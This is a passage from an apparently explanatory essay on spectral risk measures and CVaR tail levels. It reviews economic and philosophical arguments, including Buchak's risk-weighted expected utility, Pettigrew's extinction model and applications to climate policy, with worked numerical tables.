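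The exponential curve has no bend, and under it the same safeguard is worth about 466. But under every spectral measure other than the expected loss, some reductions in a catastrophe's probability count for less than they do under the expected loss. The area under the spectrum is 1, so if its height is above 1 near the worst outcomes, it must be below 1 somewhere else, and reductions there count for less. For the curves in the table, the height falls below 1 at a probability of 1% for the mixture, about 6% for the exponential curve and the power curve with γ = 70, 11% for the power curve with γ = 0.15, and 12% for the Wang transform. Someone using any of them would pay less than a risk-neutral person to cut the probability of a disaster from 30% to 20%.

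### Deriving the curve from a utility function

Economists usually describe a person's caution with a utility function, which gives the value of each outcome, so one might derive a spectrum from it. Dowd, Cotter and Sorwar tried this with two standard utility functions. Exponential utility, −e^(−kx), has constant absolute risk aversion k, meaning that a person's caution about a given gamble doesn't depend on their wealth. Power utility, (x^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), has constant relative risk aversion γ, meaning that caution about a gamble on a fixed share of wealth doesn't depend on wealth. For each function they chose a spectrum of a similar form and scaled it so that its area was 1. They then computed the risk measure for normal, Cauchy, uniform, beta and Gumbel loss distributions.

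The exponential version rose with k for all five distributions, as they had hoped. With standard normal losses, it went from 0.278 at k = 1 to 1.080 at k = 5, 1.945 at k = 25 and 2.467 at k = 100. They still had reservations, because people tend to become less averse to a given gamble as they get richer, which exponential utility doesn't allow.

In the power version with γ below 1, the measure of risk fell as γ, and so risk aversion, rose. For standard normal losses, it was 1.062 at γ = 0.1, 0.664 at γ = 0.5 and 0.096 at γ = 0.9. An earlier version of the work, *Spectral Risk Measures and the Choice of Risk Aversion Function* (2011), points out that this is compatible with the coherence axioms. The axioms govern how one measure treats different losses, and do not require a family of measures to become more cautious as its parameter rises.

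Dowd and colleagues needed the other power spectrum for γ above 1, where the measure rose with γ for all five distributions. At γ = 1, both versions equal the expected loss, so the spread of losses has no effect. They called this point a "black hole" and concluded that power spectra were poorly suited to measuring risk.

Wächter and Mazzoni (2010), in *Consistent Modeling of Risk Averse Behavior with Spectral Risk Measures*, showed that much of the problem comes from giving γ the same meaning in the spectrum as in the utility function. They measured a spectrum's caution by how fast its weights rise towards worse outcomes, relative to the size of the weights. For the power spectrum with γ below 1, this is (1 − γ) divided by the distance from the worst outcome, which falls as γ rises. The spectrum is sensible, but a higher γ makes it less cautious, and at γ = 1 it gives the expected loss.

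They also found a likely numerical error. Dowd and colleagues reported that the power measure starts at 0 when γ is close to 0, then rises to a peak and falls. But for losses spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the exact value is 1/(1 + γ), which falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 as γ rises from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.1 it is 0.909, while the published value is 0.514. The original calculation divided the range of outcomes into 10,000 slices, and at γ = 0.1 the last slice has 40% of the weight. Leaving out that slice would explain almost the entire gap.

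Dowd and colleagues also suggested that adding a constant to every loss could change whether a measure rises or falls with its parameter. Wächter and Mazzoni proved that this is impossible, because the weights always add up to 1 and so the constant shifts the measure by the same amount at every parameter value. Brandtner (2016), in *Spectral Risk Measures*, a published comment on Dowd and colleagues' article, also attributes the article's findings to misinterpretations and wrong conclusions.

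More fundamentally, utility and spectral weights describe different kinds of caution. The k in exponential utility has a unit, since k = 1 for each dollar is the same as k = 0.01 for each cent. The k in the exponential spectrum is a pure number, because it multiplies a position in the ranking of outcomes, which has no unit. An economist who estimates k from someone's insurance purchases therefore can't use that value directly in the spectrum.

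Sriboonchitta, Nguyen and Kreinovich proposed a more careful derivation, meant to produce a spectrum that gives the same buying price for a gamble as the utility function, but it also failed when Wächter and Mazzoni tested it. For a gamble that pays an amount spread evenly between 0 and 1, the utility function 1 − e^(−x) gives a buying price of about 0.46, while the matching spectrum gives 0.25. The two prices can't agree in general, because doubling every loss always doubles a spectral measure but can more than double what a person with exponential utility would pay to avoid the risk.

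Wächter and Mazzoni concluded that spectra belong to Yaari's dual theory of choice, in which each spectrum corresponds to exactly one set of preferences. Anyone justifying a particular spectrum therefore has to defend the weights themselves.

### Putting every curve on one scale

The parameters k, γ and λ have no common unit, so it is hard to tell whether an exponential curve with k = 70 is more cautious than a Wang curve with λ = 2.34. One remedy is to express the parameters in terms of a confidence level α. *Asymptotic Analysis for Spectral Risk Measures Parameterized by Confidence Level* (Kato, 2017) sets γ = 1/(1 − α) for the power curve with γ above 1 and k = tan(πα/2) for the exponential curve. At α = 0.99, γ is 100 and k is about 64. The power curve then gives very rare catastrophes the same multiplier as CVaR at 0.99, but the exponential curve gives them a smaller one, so the same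 level means something different for each family.

Van Beesten proposes a number between 0 and 1, called the degree of risk aversion, that can be calculated for any spectral measure. The definition follows from three axioms and relies on the fact that every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels.

1. Normalisation: the degree of CVaR at level α is α.
2. Mixing: for a mixture of measures, the quantity (1 − degree)^m is the weighted average of the same quantity for its components. When m = 0, the logarithm of (1 − degree) takes its place.
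3. Continuity: the degree of a smooth mixture is the limit of the degrees of finite mixtures that approximate it.

The paper calls the parameter p, but here it is m because p is the catastrophe's probability. For a mixture of CVaRs at levels α₁, α₂ and so on, with shares w₁, w₂ and so on, the only function that satisfies the axioms is

D(m) = 1 − [w₁(1 − α₁)^m + w₂(1 − α₂)^m + …]^(1/m).

At m = 0, the bracket becomes the geometric mean of the tail fractions. (The paper's printed formula for CVaR lacks the factor 1/(1 − α), though the later derivations include it.)

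An equal mixture of expected loss and CVaR at 0.99 has tail fractions of 1 and 0.01. At m = 1, their ordinary average is 0.505, which gives a degree of 0.495. At m = 0, their geometric mean is 0.1, which gives a degree of 0.90. At m = −1, their harmonic mean is about 0.02, which gives a degree of 0.98. The level of the equivalent CVaR therefore depends on m, and a lower m puts more emphasis on the most cautious components.

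| Weighting | Degree at m = 1 | Degree at m = 0 | Degree at m = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Half expected loss, half CVaR at 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.90 | 0.980 |
| Exponential, k = 70 | 0.971 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Power, γ = 70 | 0.972 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Wang, λ = 2.34 | 0.902 | 0.983 | 1 |
| Power, γ = 0.15 | 0.739 | 0.997 | 1 |

The power curve with γ = 0.15 is less cautious than the exponential curve at m = 1 and more cautious at m = 0, so which curve is more cautious depends on m.

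Two values of m have a simple meaning. At m = 1, the degree is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, applied to how the spectrum distributes weight over outcomes. It is 0 when every outcome gets equal weight and 1 when the worst outcome gets all of it. At m = −1, the degree is 1 − 1/φ(1), the level at which CVaR applies the same multiplier as the curve to a vanishingly rare catastrophe. A multiplier of 50.5 gives a degree of 0.980, and an unlimited multiplier gives 1. Van Beesten regards −1 as a natural lower bound for m, because below it one measure can receive a lower degree than another even if it never gives a smaller value.

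Van Beesten recommends choosing m according to how heavy the tail of the losses is. Extreme-value theory measures this by the index ξ, the same exponent that measured the Pareto tail of catastrophe sizes earlier. An exponential tail has ξ = 0. For ξ below 1, the recommendation is m = −ξ, because for a generalised Pareto loss with index ξ, the spectral measure gives the same number as CVaR at level D(−ξ). When ξ = 0.5, the half-and-half mixture has a degree of 0.967, so for such losses it gives the same figure as CVaR at level 0.967.

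This makes m partly an empirical question, which is better than choosing it by taste. But the advice covers only how to translate a curve into a level, not whether 0.967 is a good level. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there may be no data from which to estimate ξ. Van Beesten also suggests working in reverse, where a decision maker states how conservative to be towards several tail shapes and an analyst finds a curve that fits. The answers can't be fully independent, since the degree can never fall as ξ rises. Enough answers would determine the whole curve, because the degrees at m = 1, 2, 3 and so on identify a spectral measure uniquely.

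### When a higher level is less cautious

CVaR never falls when its level rises, so someone who uses a higher level will pay at least as much to remove all their risk as someone who uses a lower one. The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt compared people's risk aversion in this way. *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity* (2023) contrasts comparisons of this kind with a stronger one from Stephen Ross, which also covers cases where a person removes only some of their risk.

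The distinction matters for CVaR. Suppose a business has a 2% chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise faces a bet with equal chances of winning or losing 10. The owner can pay to cancel the bet but can do nothing about the larger loss.

| Level α | CVaR with the bet | CVaR without the bet | Most the owner would pay to cancel the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 49.6 | 40 | 9.6 |
| 0.90 | 208 | 200 | 8 |
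| 0.95 | 406 | 400 | 6 |
| 0.98 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Once the level reaches 0.50, raising it further makes the owner less willing to insure against the bet, because the catastrophe makes up more of the tail and the bet's losses make up less. At 0.98, the tail contains only the catastrophe, and the owner is as indifferent to the bet as someone who cares only about expected loss.

Smooth curves do not remove the effect. Under the exponential spectrum, the owner would pay 2.3 at k = 1, 7.6 at k = 5, 6.1 at k = 25 and 2.5 at k = 70. Under the power spectrum with γ above 1, the amount falls from 8.5 at γ = 5 to 2.4 at γ = 70.

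Brandtner and Kürsten (2015), in *Decision making with Expected Shortfall and spectral risk measures*, proved that this is a general feature. Ross's comparison can't rank all the members by risk aversion within the CVaR, exponential and power families. As a result, a person may pay less for insurance and put more money into a risky asset as the risk parameter rises, as they explained in an earlier conference version, *Decision making with Conditional Value-at-Risk and spectral risk measures* (2014). The conflict disappears when returns are jointly normal, because a higher level then only raises the multiple of the standard deviation in CVaR.

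Raising the tail level makes a person more cautious about their total risk, but it can make them less cautious in decisions about one part of that risk, and most real decisions are of this kind. A government that raises its level because it worries about a catastrophe it can't prevent may spend less on preventing ordinary accidents as a result.

For total risk, the correct test is Brandtner and Kürsten's, in which one curve is more cautious than another if its accumulated weight g(p) is at least as large at every p. The measure that Wächter and Mazzoni proposed instead compares how steeply the curves rise at each point. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022), a review, reports that a curve that is steeper in this sense everywhere is more cautious, but that a curve can be more cautious without being steeper everywhere. CVaR at 0.99 passes Brandtner and Kürsten's test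 against the half-and-half mixture and against the exponential curve with k = 70. It fails against the Wang curve, which gives more weight than CVaR does to a catastrophe with a probability of 0.1% and less to one with a probability of 5%, so neither of the two is more cautious overall.

### Choosing a shape

A curve can remove the abrupt change in weight at the edge of the tail, but someone who couldn't justify a level of 0.99 now has to justify the shape of a whole curve. The choice between the two structures in the previous section shows how much that shape matters. Failure costs 1,000, the basic design fails with probability 5%, and the reinforced design costs 300 more and fails with probability 0.8%.

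| Weighting | Basic design | Reinforced design | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.99 | 1,000 | 1,100 | Basic |
| Half expected loss, half CVaR at 0.99 | 525 | 704 | Basic |
| Exponential, k = 70 | 970 | 729 | Reinforced |
| Power, γ = 70 | 972 | 730 | Reinforced |
| Wang, λ = 2.34 | 757 | 773 | Basic |
| Power, γ = 0.15 | 638 | 785 | Basic |

All the curves below the first row give the same result for a catastrophe with a probability of 1%, but they give different results for the design. The mixture responds to probabilities above 1%, but that isn't enough to make it rank the safer structure higher.

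Adjusting the parameter doesn't always help either. With the exponential curve, the reinforced design is preferred for any k from about 10 to 150. With the Wang curve it is never preferred, because no value of λ justifies paying more than 298 for the reinforcement. With the power curve for γ below 1, the limit is 174. An analyst who picks the Wang family for convenience therefore rules out the reinforced design before choosing λ.

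Smooth curves also leave a second abrupt jump in place, in decisions about how much of a risk to take. Suppose each unit of a project earns 6 for certain and carries a 0.1% chance of losing 100, with every unit failing together. Under the half-and-half mixture, a unit's risk is 5.05 − 6 = −0.95, so each extra unit lowers the total risk and the owner should build as many as possible. Under the exponential curve it is 6.76 − 6 = 0.76, and the owner should build none. Doubling the project doubles its measured risk, so a size in between is never better than both extremes. The 2022 review reports Brandtner's similar finding that investors who trade off expected return against a spectral measure put either everything or nothing into the risky portfolio, and that a small change in their risk aversion can switch them from one to the other.

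Simple weight curves are easier to compute with. *Spectral Risk Measures* (2012) extends Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula from CVaR to spectral measures in general, but the computer has to search a much larger space of decisions. A mixture of a few CVaRs needs only one reserve η for each level.

The mixture of expected loss and CVaR is also easier to explain than a smooth curve, because its two parameters follow from the answers to two questions. The first is how heavily to weight a very rare catastrophe, as a multiple of its probability. The second is how much a reduction in the catastrophe's probability should count, relative to expected loss, when the catastrophe is already likely enough to fill the tail. If the answers are 20 and 0.8, expected loss gets a share of 0.8 and CVaR gets a share of 0.2. CVaR must contribute the other 19.2 of the multiplier, so its tail fraction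 is 0.2/19.2 and its level is about 0.99. Anyone using this method still has to justify the 20 and the 0.8.

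## Philosophical arguments about how much weight worse outcomes may get

Any spectrum or mixture of levels gives some outcomes more weight than their probability. Philosophers disagree about whether, and how far, a reasonable person may do this. Most of their arguments start from expected utility theory, which allows no extra weight. Lara Buchak, who rejects that theory, has suggested a rough numerical limit.

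### Expected utility and level 0

Under expected utility theory, a person should choose the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. *Risk*, a chapter from a decision theory course, argues for this rule on the grounds that a good rule should consider every outcome an act might bring about and weight each in proportion to its probability. If losses are measured in utility, as they are from here on, CVaR meets both conditions only at level 0.

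Expected utility theory allows for caution about money. Someone who would suffer more from losing a second $1,000 than from losing the first will turn down a fair bet. When losses are measured in utility, their size already reflects this caution, so an expected utility theorist would say that raising the tail level as well counts it twice.

In practice it can be hard to tell the two kinds of caution apart. As long as a catastrophe has a probability below 10%, CVaR at level 0.9 treats a loss of 1,000 exactly as expected utility treats a loss of 10,000. Two officials could therefore agree on every safety measure even if one uses level 0.9 and the other uses level 0 but thinks the catastrophe is ten times as bad. They would disagree once the probability of the catastrophe rose above 10%.

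The best-known evidence against expected utility theory comes from four lotteries that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, describes them as draws from 100 numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
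| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A and C to D, but no assignment of utilities can explain both preferences. A and B pay the same on tickets 1–89, as do C and D, so only the last 11 tickets can matter. On those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D.

Defenders of expected utility can add regret to the description of the outcomes. Someone who draws ticket 100 in lottery A has given up a certain million, which may feel worse than winning nothing in lottery C. Some people also argue from axioms that risk aversion is irrational even for a bet with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100. Stefánsson (2018) finds that the strongest of these arguments depends on an assumption which people who accept risk aversion have reason to doubt.

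### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility, which Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, applies to climate policy. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ is the utility of the second worst, and so on, and P₂ is the chance of getting the second-worst outcome or better. The risk function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50% chance counts for only a quarter of its size.

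Suppose a law degree gives a 99% chance of a career worth 1, and music school a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Failure is worth 0 in both cases. Expected utility slightly favours music, 1 against 0.99. If r(p) = p² replaces the probability of success, law is worth 0.98 and music 0.1, and music school would be the better choice only if a successful music career were worth more than 98.

The risk function r(p) is the total weight on the best fraction p of outcomes, and the distortion function g(p) is the total weight on the worst fraction p, so g(p) = 1 − r(1 − p). A risk function p^k with k above 1 therefore gives the power spectrum with γ = k, applied to utilities. For CVaR at level α, r is zero up to α and then rises linearly to 1.

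With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, the theory reproduces the usual preferences in Allais's lotteries, B over A and C over D. B is worth 1 and A 0.990, while C is worth 0.020 and D 0.012. CVaR can't produce both preferences at any level, whatever the utilities. At levels below 0.1, it discards part of the chance of winning $5 million and weights everything else in proportion, so anyone who prefers B to A must also prefer D to C. At levels of 0.1 and above, it ignores the whole 10% chance of $5 million, so C is worth nothing and is never better than D. The paradox may therefore justify extra weight on worse outcomes, but it doesn't support ignoring all outcomes better than a cut-off. The half-and-half mixture of expected loss and CVaR at 0.99 fits both preferences, with B worth 1 and A 0.545, and C worth 0.10 and D 0.055.

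### Choosing for other people

Buchak thinks many risk functions are reasonable. A person choosing for themselves has to balance prudence (making sure the worse outcomes are not too bad or too likely) against venturesomeness (making sure the better ones are very good). No argument shows that one balance is correct for everyone, so there would be no single correct tail level for choices that affect only oneself.

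When we decide for other people rather than ourselves, under Buchak's Risk Principle we should use their own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume that they have "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason", so that nobody can complain that we exposed them to a risk they might reasonably have refused. For example, a carpool driver who finds that the seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but can get the belts repaired and arrive late without asking, even if every passenger would have preferred to take the risk.

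One could instead assume that strangers have average attitudes. Buchak replies that if we can infer from information about a group what a member would accept, the principle already allows us to use it, and that otherwise the cautious default applies. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, finds this too strict, because the default would apply even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the person would refuse the risk. His version uses evidence about people's attitudes but gives extra weight to cautious attitudes. He imagines eight roped climbers, three of whom would rather turn back than risk a fall that would injure them all, and thinks their leader should turn back.

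Pettigrew suggests averaging the group's risk functions, giving more weight to the more cautious members. Suppose half of a group is risk-neutral, the other half has r(p) = p^2.5, and each cautious member counts twice. The average then gives a very rare catastrophe a weight multiplier of 2. Under the Risk Principle, the multiplier for a stranger would be 2.5 if r(p) = p^2.5 were the most cautious reasonable attitude. So his version needs survey evidence as well as a moral judgement about how much extra weight to give the cautious.

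### A limit of five to one

Applying the Risk Principle requires specifying the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable. Buchak suggests that it isn't unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but that this is close to the limit. She stresses that the numbers are very speculative, but adds that the ratio roughly matches Nord's findings on how people weigh others' medical outcomes.

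In symbols, the limit is r(0.5) = 1/6. A person at the limit would accept a sure gain of 17 in place of a coin toss for 100 or nothing. Buchak also gives r(p) = p^2.5 as an example of a fairly cautious attitude. This function puts 2.5% of the weight on the worst 1% of outcomes, 12% on the worst 5% and 82% on the worst half, so the worst half gets just under five times the weight of the best half.

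On this view, maximin, which ranks options only by their worst possible outcome, is unreasonably cautious because it gives no weight to venturesomeness. CVaR approaches maximin as its level approaches 1, so the same objection should apply to CVaR well before its level reaches 1. The next table shows how several weightings treat the two halves.

| Weighting | Weight on the better half | Worse half relative to better half | Multiplier for a very rare catastrophe |
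|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR at 0.40 | 16.7% | 5 | 1.67 |
| Power, γ = 2.5 | 17.7% | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| CVaR at 0.60 | 0 | No limit | 2.5 |
| CVaR at 0.975 | 0 | No limit | 40 |
| Half expected loss, half CVaR at 0.99 | 25% | 3 | 50.5 |
| One third expected loss, two thirds CVaR at 0.99 | 16.7% | 5 | 67 |

The power curve has the same multiplier as CVaR at level 0.60. Van Beesten's degree of risk aversion also gives a level of 0.60 at m = −1, but 0.43 at m = 1. All of these levels are far below 0.975, where the multiplier is 40.

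CVaR at 0.60 still exceeds the five-to-one limit, as does CVaR at any level above 0.40. At levels of 0.5 and above, the better half of outcomes gets no weight, so someone who used such a level for a personal choice would take a certain gain of 1 over a coin toss for 100 or nothing.

The last two rows of the table show a larger problem with the five-to-one limit. Both mixtures keep to it, yet they multiply the probability of a very rare catastrophe by 50 or more. The limit fixes the total weight on the worse half of outcomes but not how that weight is divided within it. It therefore allows any multiplier from 1.67 upwards for such a catastrophe, and the figure of 2.5 comes from the power curve that Buchak chose as an example. Her full definition covers rare catastrophes, since it refers to the greatest reasonable weight on the worst p of outcomes for every p. But she gives a number only for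 p = 0.5, so the limit doesn't determine how heavily to weight a disaster with a probability of 0.1%.

In the same article, Buchak makes the less speculative judgement that if the chance of success in music were 98% instead of 10%, it would be unreasonable to choose law. Among power curves, this rules out only exponents above about 227. Among CVaR levels, it rules out those from about 0.979 up to 0.99, because CVaR at those levels leaves out most or all of the outcomes in which the music career succeeds. From 0.99 up, both careers have a CVaR of zero, so CVaR doesn't rank one above the other. At 0.975, music still has the higher CVaR, 2 against 0.6, so this judgement allows far higher levels than the five-to-one limit does.

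### The climate case

Buchak applies the Risk Principle to a simplified choice between two climate policies. If governments allow any level of emissions, there is a 5% chance of drastic warming, with a utility of −10,000 for future people, and a 95% chance of a utility of 500. If they limit emissions, the chance of drastic warming falls to 1%, but the utility without drastic warming is 0.

| Weighting | Loss if emissions are allowed | Loss if emissions are limited | Lower loss |
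|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 25 | 100 | Allow |
| CVaR at 0.15 | 118 | 118 | Tie |
| CVaR at 0.60 | 813 | 250 | Limit |
| Power, γ = 2.5 | 764 | 248 | Limit |
| CVaR at 0.975 | 10,000 | 4,000 | Limit |
| CVaR at 0.99 and above | 10,000 | 10,000 | Tie |

Expected utility narrowly favours allowing emissions, but a little caution reverses the choice. CVaR ranks limiting emissions higher at levels between 0.15 and 0.99, and a power curve does so once its exponent exceeds about 1.18. At that exponent, the worse half of outcomes gets about 1.3 times the weight of the better half. So even if the five-to-one limit is much too high, future people are still supposed to prefer the same option in this example.

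The level matters more as the benefit of allowing emissions grows. An expected utility maximiser would give up a benefit of up to about 420 for the lower risk, and someone with r(p) = p^2.5 would give up as much as about 1,090. Someone using CVaR at 0.975 would give up any benefit, however large, because drastic warming fills the tail under the first policy and the benefit lies outside it. Buchak wants large sacrifices, "but not without limit", and she objects to maximin because it ignores how much precaution sacrifices.

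Drastic warming also affects people alive now, but its utility for them is only −1,000, so they prefer to allow emissions unless they are extremely cautious. Buchak argues that future people's preferences should count at least equally, because future people are at least as numerous and have more to lose. Whether this argument favors limiting emissions depends on the exponent. Suppose present people are risk-neutral, there is one future person for each of them, and we add up everyone's risk-weighted utility. Limiting emissions then wins only if the exponent for future people is above about 2.3, which is not far below 2.5. With two future people for each present person, 1.7 is enough. The speculative exponent therefore matters when precaution burdens the people who must take it.

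### Infinite weight on the worst outcome

CVaR at level 0.99 and maximin both rank the two climate policies equally, although one is five times as likely to end in disaster. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) shows that a rule can put the worst outcome ahead of everything else and still take its probability into account.

In Buchak's theory the decision weights run from 0 to 1, but Easwaran lets them run over any interval. Using a different finite interval doesn't change any choices, just as measuring utility in other units wouldn't. An infinite interval allows new preferences, such as those given by the risk function R(p) = −log(1 − p). Here the worst outcome has infinite weight, so the option with the better worst outcome is always preferred. If two options have the same worst outcome, we can set its utility to zero and compare what remains, which is finite.

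The two climate policies share a worst outcome, so this rule compares the rest. Allowing emissions scores 10,500 × log 20, about 31,500, and limiting them scores 10,000 × log 100, about 46,100, so the rule favors limiting emissions. But the infinite weight makes the rule extreme. If limiting emissions carried a one-in-a-billion chance of an outcome worth −10,001, the rule would favor allowing them, despite the 5% chance of −10,000.

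Easwaran's reason for building the rule this way also counts against CVaR. The theory of risk-weighted utility treats decision theory as reasoning about means to ends, so improving any possible outcome and leaving the rest unchanged should improve the option. Every slice of outcomes must therefore have some weight. Maximin gives zero weight to everything but the worst outcome, and CVaR gives zero weight to the best α of outcomes. Buchak says every scenario matters to some degree even to a very cautious person. On that view, every CVaR level above 0 is defective, but a mixture that includes some expected loss is not.

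### When extinction is not the worst outcome

A cautious weighting protects against whichever listed outcome is worst, which may not be the one its user had in mind. Pettigrew shows this with a model of four possible futures for humanity, in which utility counts years of extremely happy human life and misery counts negatively.

| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
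| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 or raise it by the same amount, and the probabilities of the other three outcomes rise or fall in proportion. Expected utility strongly favours lowering it, since the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. But a risk-avoidant donor gives the miserable future more weight and the happy one less. With r(p) = p^k, Pettigrew finds that the donor should work to hasten extinction if k is above 1.5. The switch actually comes at k of about 1.41, well inside the limit Buchak suggests.

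CVaR switches to favoring extinction almost as soon as the level rises above zero. At level 0.00001, it ignores the best 1 in 100,000 of outcomes, which make up the entire long happy future. The remaining miserable future contributes about −10¹² and the mediocre one about 10¹¹, so extinction looks like an improvement. This holds at every higher level until the tail contains only the miserable future.

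The result holds for exponents of 1.5 or more when Pettigrew varies the probability of extinction and the effect of the donation. It can fail if part of the money also improves the quality of the future, though with k = 2 the donation would have to shift the odds very strongly towards good futures. The result is more sensitive to two other assumptions. With k = 2.5, it reverses if the miserable future is slightly less than a tenth as likely as he assumes, or if the mediocre future is slightly more than ten times as valuable. He values the mediocre future as highly as ten years of extremely happy life for ten billion people. A donor who thinks a billion years of mediocre civilisation is worth much more than that would try to prevent extinction.

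Pettigrew doesn't recommend hastening extinction. He says that many readers will take the conclusion as a reason to reject the ethical theory behind the model, but he stays agnostic himself. For anyone setting a tail level, the model shows that the result depends on the worst outcome included in the scale of losses. A higher level makes preventing human extinction more urgent if the analyst assumes that no outcome is worse, but it can have the opposite effect if the scale includes a worse outcome.

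### People who may never exist

Mogensen accepts for the sake of argument that we should respect other people's attitudes to risk, but denies that this tells us how to choose between extinction and survival. To combine many people's interests under risk, we can either work out each person's risk-weighted welfare and add up the results, or add up everyone's welfare within each outcome and apply the risk function to the totals, as Pettigrew does.

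The two methods can disagree. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok both have the usual preferences about Allais's lotteries. We can give Afryea lottery B and Beom-seok lottery C, or Afryea lottery A and Beom-seok lottery D. Both prefer the first arrangement. But on every ticket the two arrangements pay the same pair of prizes, though not always to the same people, so a method based on totals ranks them equally. Mogensen argues that if we respect the pair's attitudes, we must favour the arrangement they both want, so we have to start from each person's own risk-weighted welfare.

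In a choice between extinction and a long future, almost everyone who could exist will exist only if humanity survives. These people have no level of welfare in the outcomes where they never exist, so their risk-weighted welfare is undefined. Counting only people who are certain to exist avoids the problem, but leaves the attitudes of future people out of the decision. Assigning zero welfare to people who never exist would also avoid it, but Mogensen finds it incredible that non-existent people have a welfare level at all.

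A third way out is to calculate each person's risk-weighted welfare assuming that their population exists, and then apply the risk function again across the possible populations. Mogensen gives a case in which this goes wrong. Two gambles are the same except that, in one of three equally likely states, the second adds a person whose life is worth living. With r(p) = p², the first gamble scores 6.67 and the second 4.56. Adding the person gives two states the same population, so the method applies the risk discount to them twice.

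Pettigrew has replied that we must justify our choice of risk function to others, while the probabilities and values may come from elsewhere. Mogensen answers that if we choose the arrangement of lotteries that both people dislike, we can't defend it by pointing to their shared risk function, because the totals tie under every risk function.

The objection does not undermine the Risk Principle for people who will exist whatever we do, so the principle could still justify a cautious weight on a disaster that would kill people now alive. The principle gives less support to Buchak's climate case than her table suggests, because the table treats future people as one fixed group, while climate policy over a century or two also affects who is born.

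### Tossing a coin between two equal options

The remaining objections concern the form of the weighting, and they apply to CVaR as much as to Buchak's theory. In *Rational risk-aversion*, Williamson and Bottomley (2024) defend Betweenness, the axiom that someone who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent between either option and letting a coin decide.

The earlier example of the plan under review shows that CVaR violates this axiom. At level 0.9, the plan's CVaR was 10 after either finding, but 14.5 while the two findings were equally likely. A person using this level would accept an extra loss of up to 4.5 to avoid a coin toss between the findings, although they are indifferent between the two. Buchak's theory also violates the axiom. With r(p) = p², a certain gain of 25 is worth exactly as much as a coin toss for 100 or nothing, but a coin toss between these two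 options is worth only 18.75.

A defender of risk weighting can reply that tossing the coin changes the whole range of possible results, which a cautious person cares about. This reply is coherent, but it means accepting that someone could pay to avoid a choice between two things they value equally, which expected utility never implies.

Williamson and Bottomley also object that risk-weighted utility treats risk the same way whether a person gambles for loose change or for millions. CVaR does too, because it is positively homogeneous. An official who adopts level 0.99 because human extinction is at stake therefore has no reason within the theory to use a lower level for a parking policy. The official could use different levels for different decisions, but would then need a rule for decisions that involve both large and small losses.

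Their alternative is weighted-linear utility theory, in which an outcome's weight depends on how good it is, not on its rank. If a catastrophe has w times the weight of the normal outcome and occurs with probability p, its share of the total weight is pw/(pw + 1 − p). With w = 100, this is 9% at a probability of 0.1%, 50% at 1% and 84% at 5%. The share does not saturate, because it keeps rising until the catastrophe is certain. The theory satisfies Betweenness, and w can be larger for larger losses. But somebody still has to choose w, which for a very rare catastrophe has the same role as the multiplier 1/(1 − α) in CVaR.

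### How finely to describe the outcomes

The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argue that Buchak's theory fails to explain the usual preferences between Allais's lotteries once we describe the prizes properly. A million dollars can lead to many possible lives, some of them unhappy, so they replace each prize with a bell-shaped range of utilities, centred on 0, 1 and 2, and apply the risk function to the whole range. If the spread of each range is 0.2 or more, no exponent in r(p) = p^k produces the usual preferences. If the spread is 0.1, only exponents between about 2.05 and 2.9 produce them, and the person has to be almost certain that life with the million would be better than life without it.

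Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* (2017) gives two answers. The first is that the ranges may be skewed rather than bell-shaped. A million dollars makes very bad lives unlikely without ruling them out, so the range with the money should have a long tail on the bad side, and the range without it should have a long tail on the good side. If the ranges are strongly skewed in this way and $5 million is worth only 1.3 times as much as $1 million, r(p) = p² gives the usual preferences with spreads of up to 0.17. The second is that people may take the lotteries at face value and treat the prizes as final, in which case the theory captures their reasoning that a guaranteed good result is worth protecting.

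The second answer justifies using Allais's lotteries as evidence, but it doesn't help with real decisions, where nobody can stipulate that the outcomes are final. Expected utility avoids the difficulty because replacing any group of outcomes with its average doesn't change the result. CVaR doesn't allow this. The earlier catastrophe, which costs either 500 or 1,500, has a CVaR of 1,500 at level 0.99 when its probability is 2%, but an analyst who records it as a single outcome with the average cost gets 1,000. Splitting a catastrophe into better and worse versions can therefore raise its measured risk without changing the level or anyone's beliefs. A level that seems sensible for a short list of outcomes may be more cautious than intended for a detailed one.

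## Levels set by financial and insurance regulators

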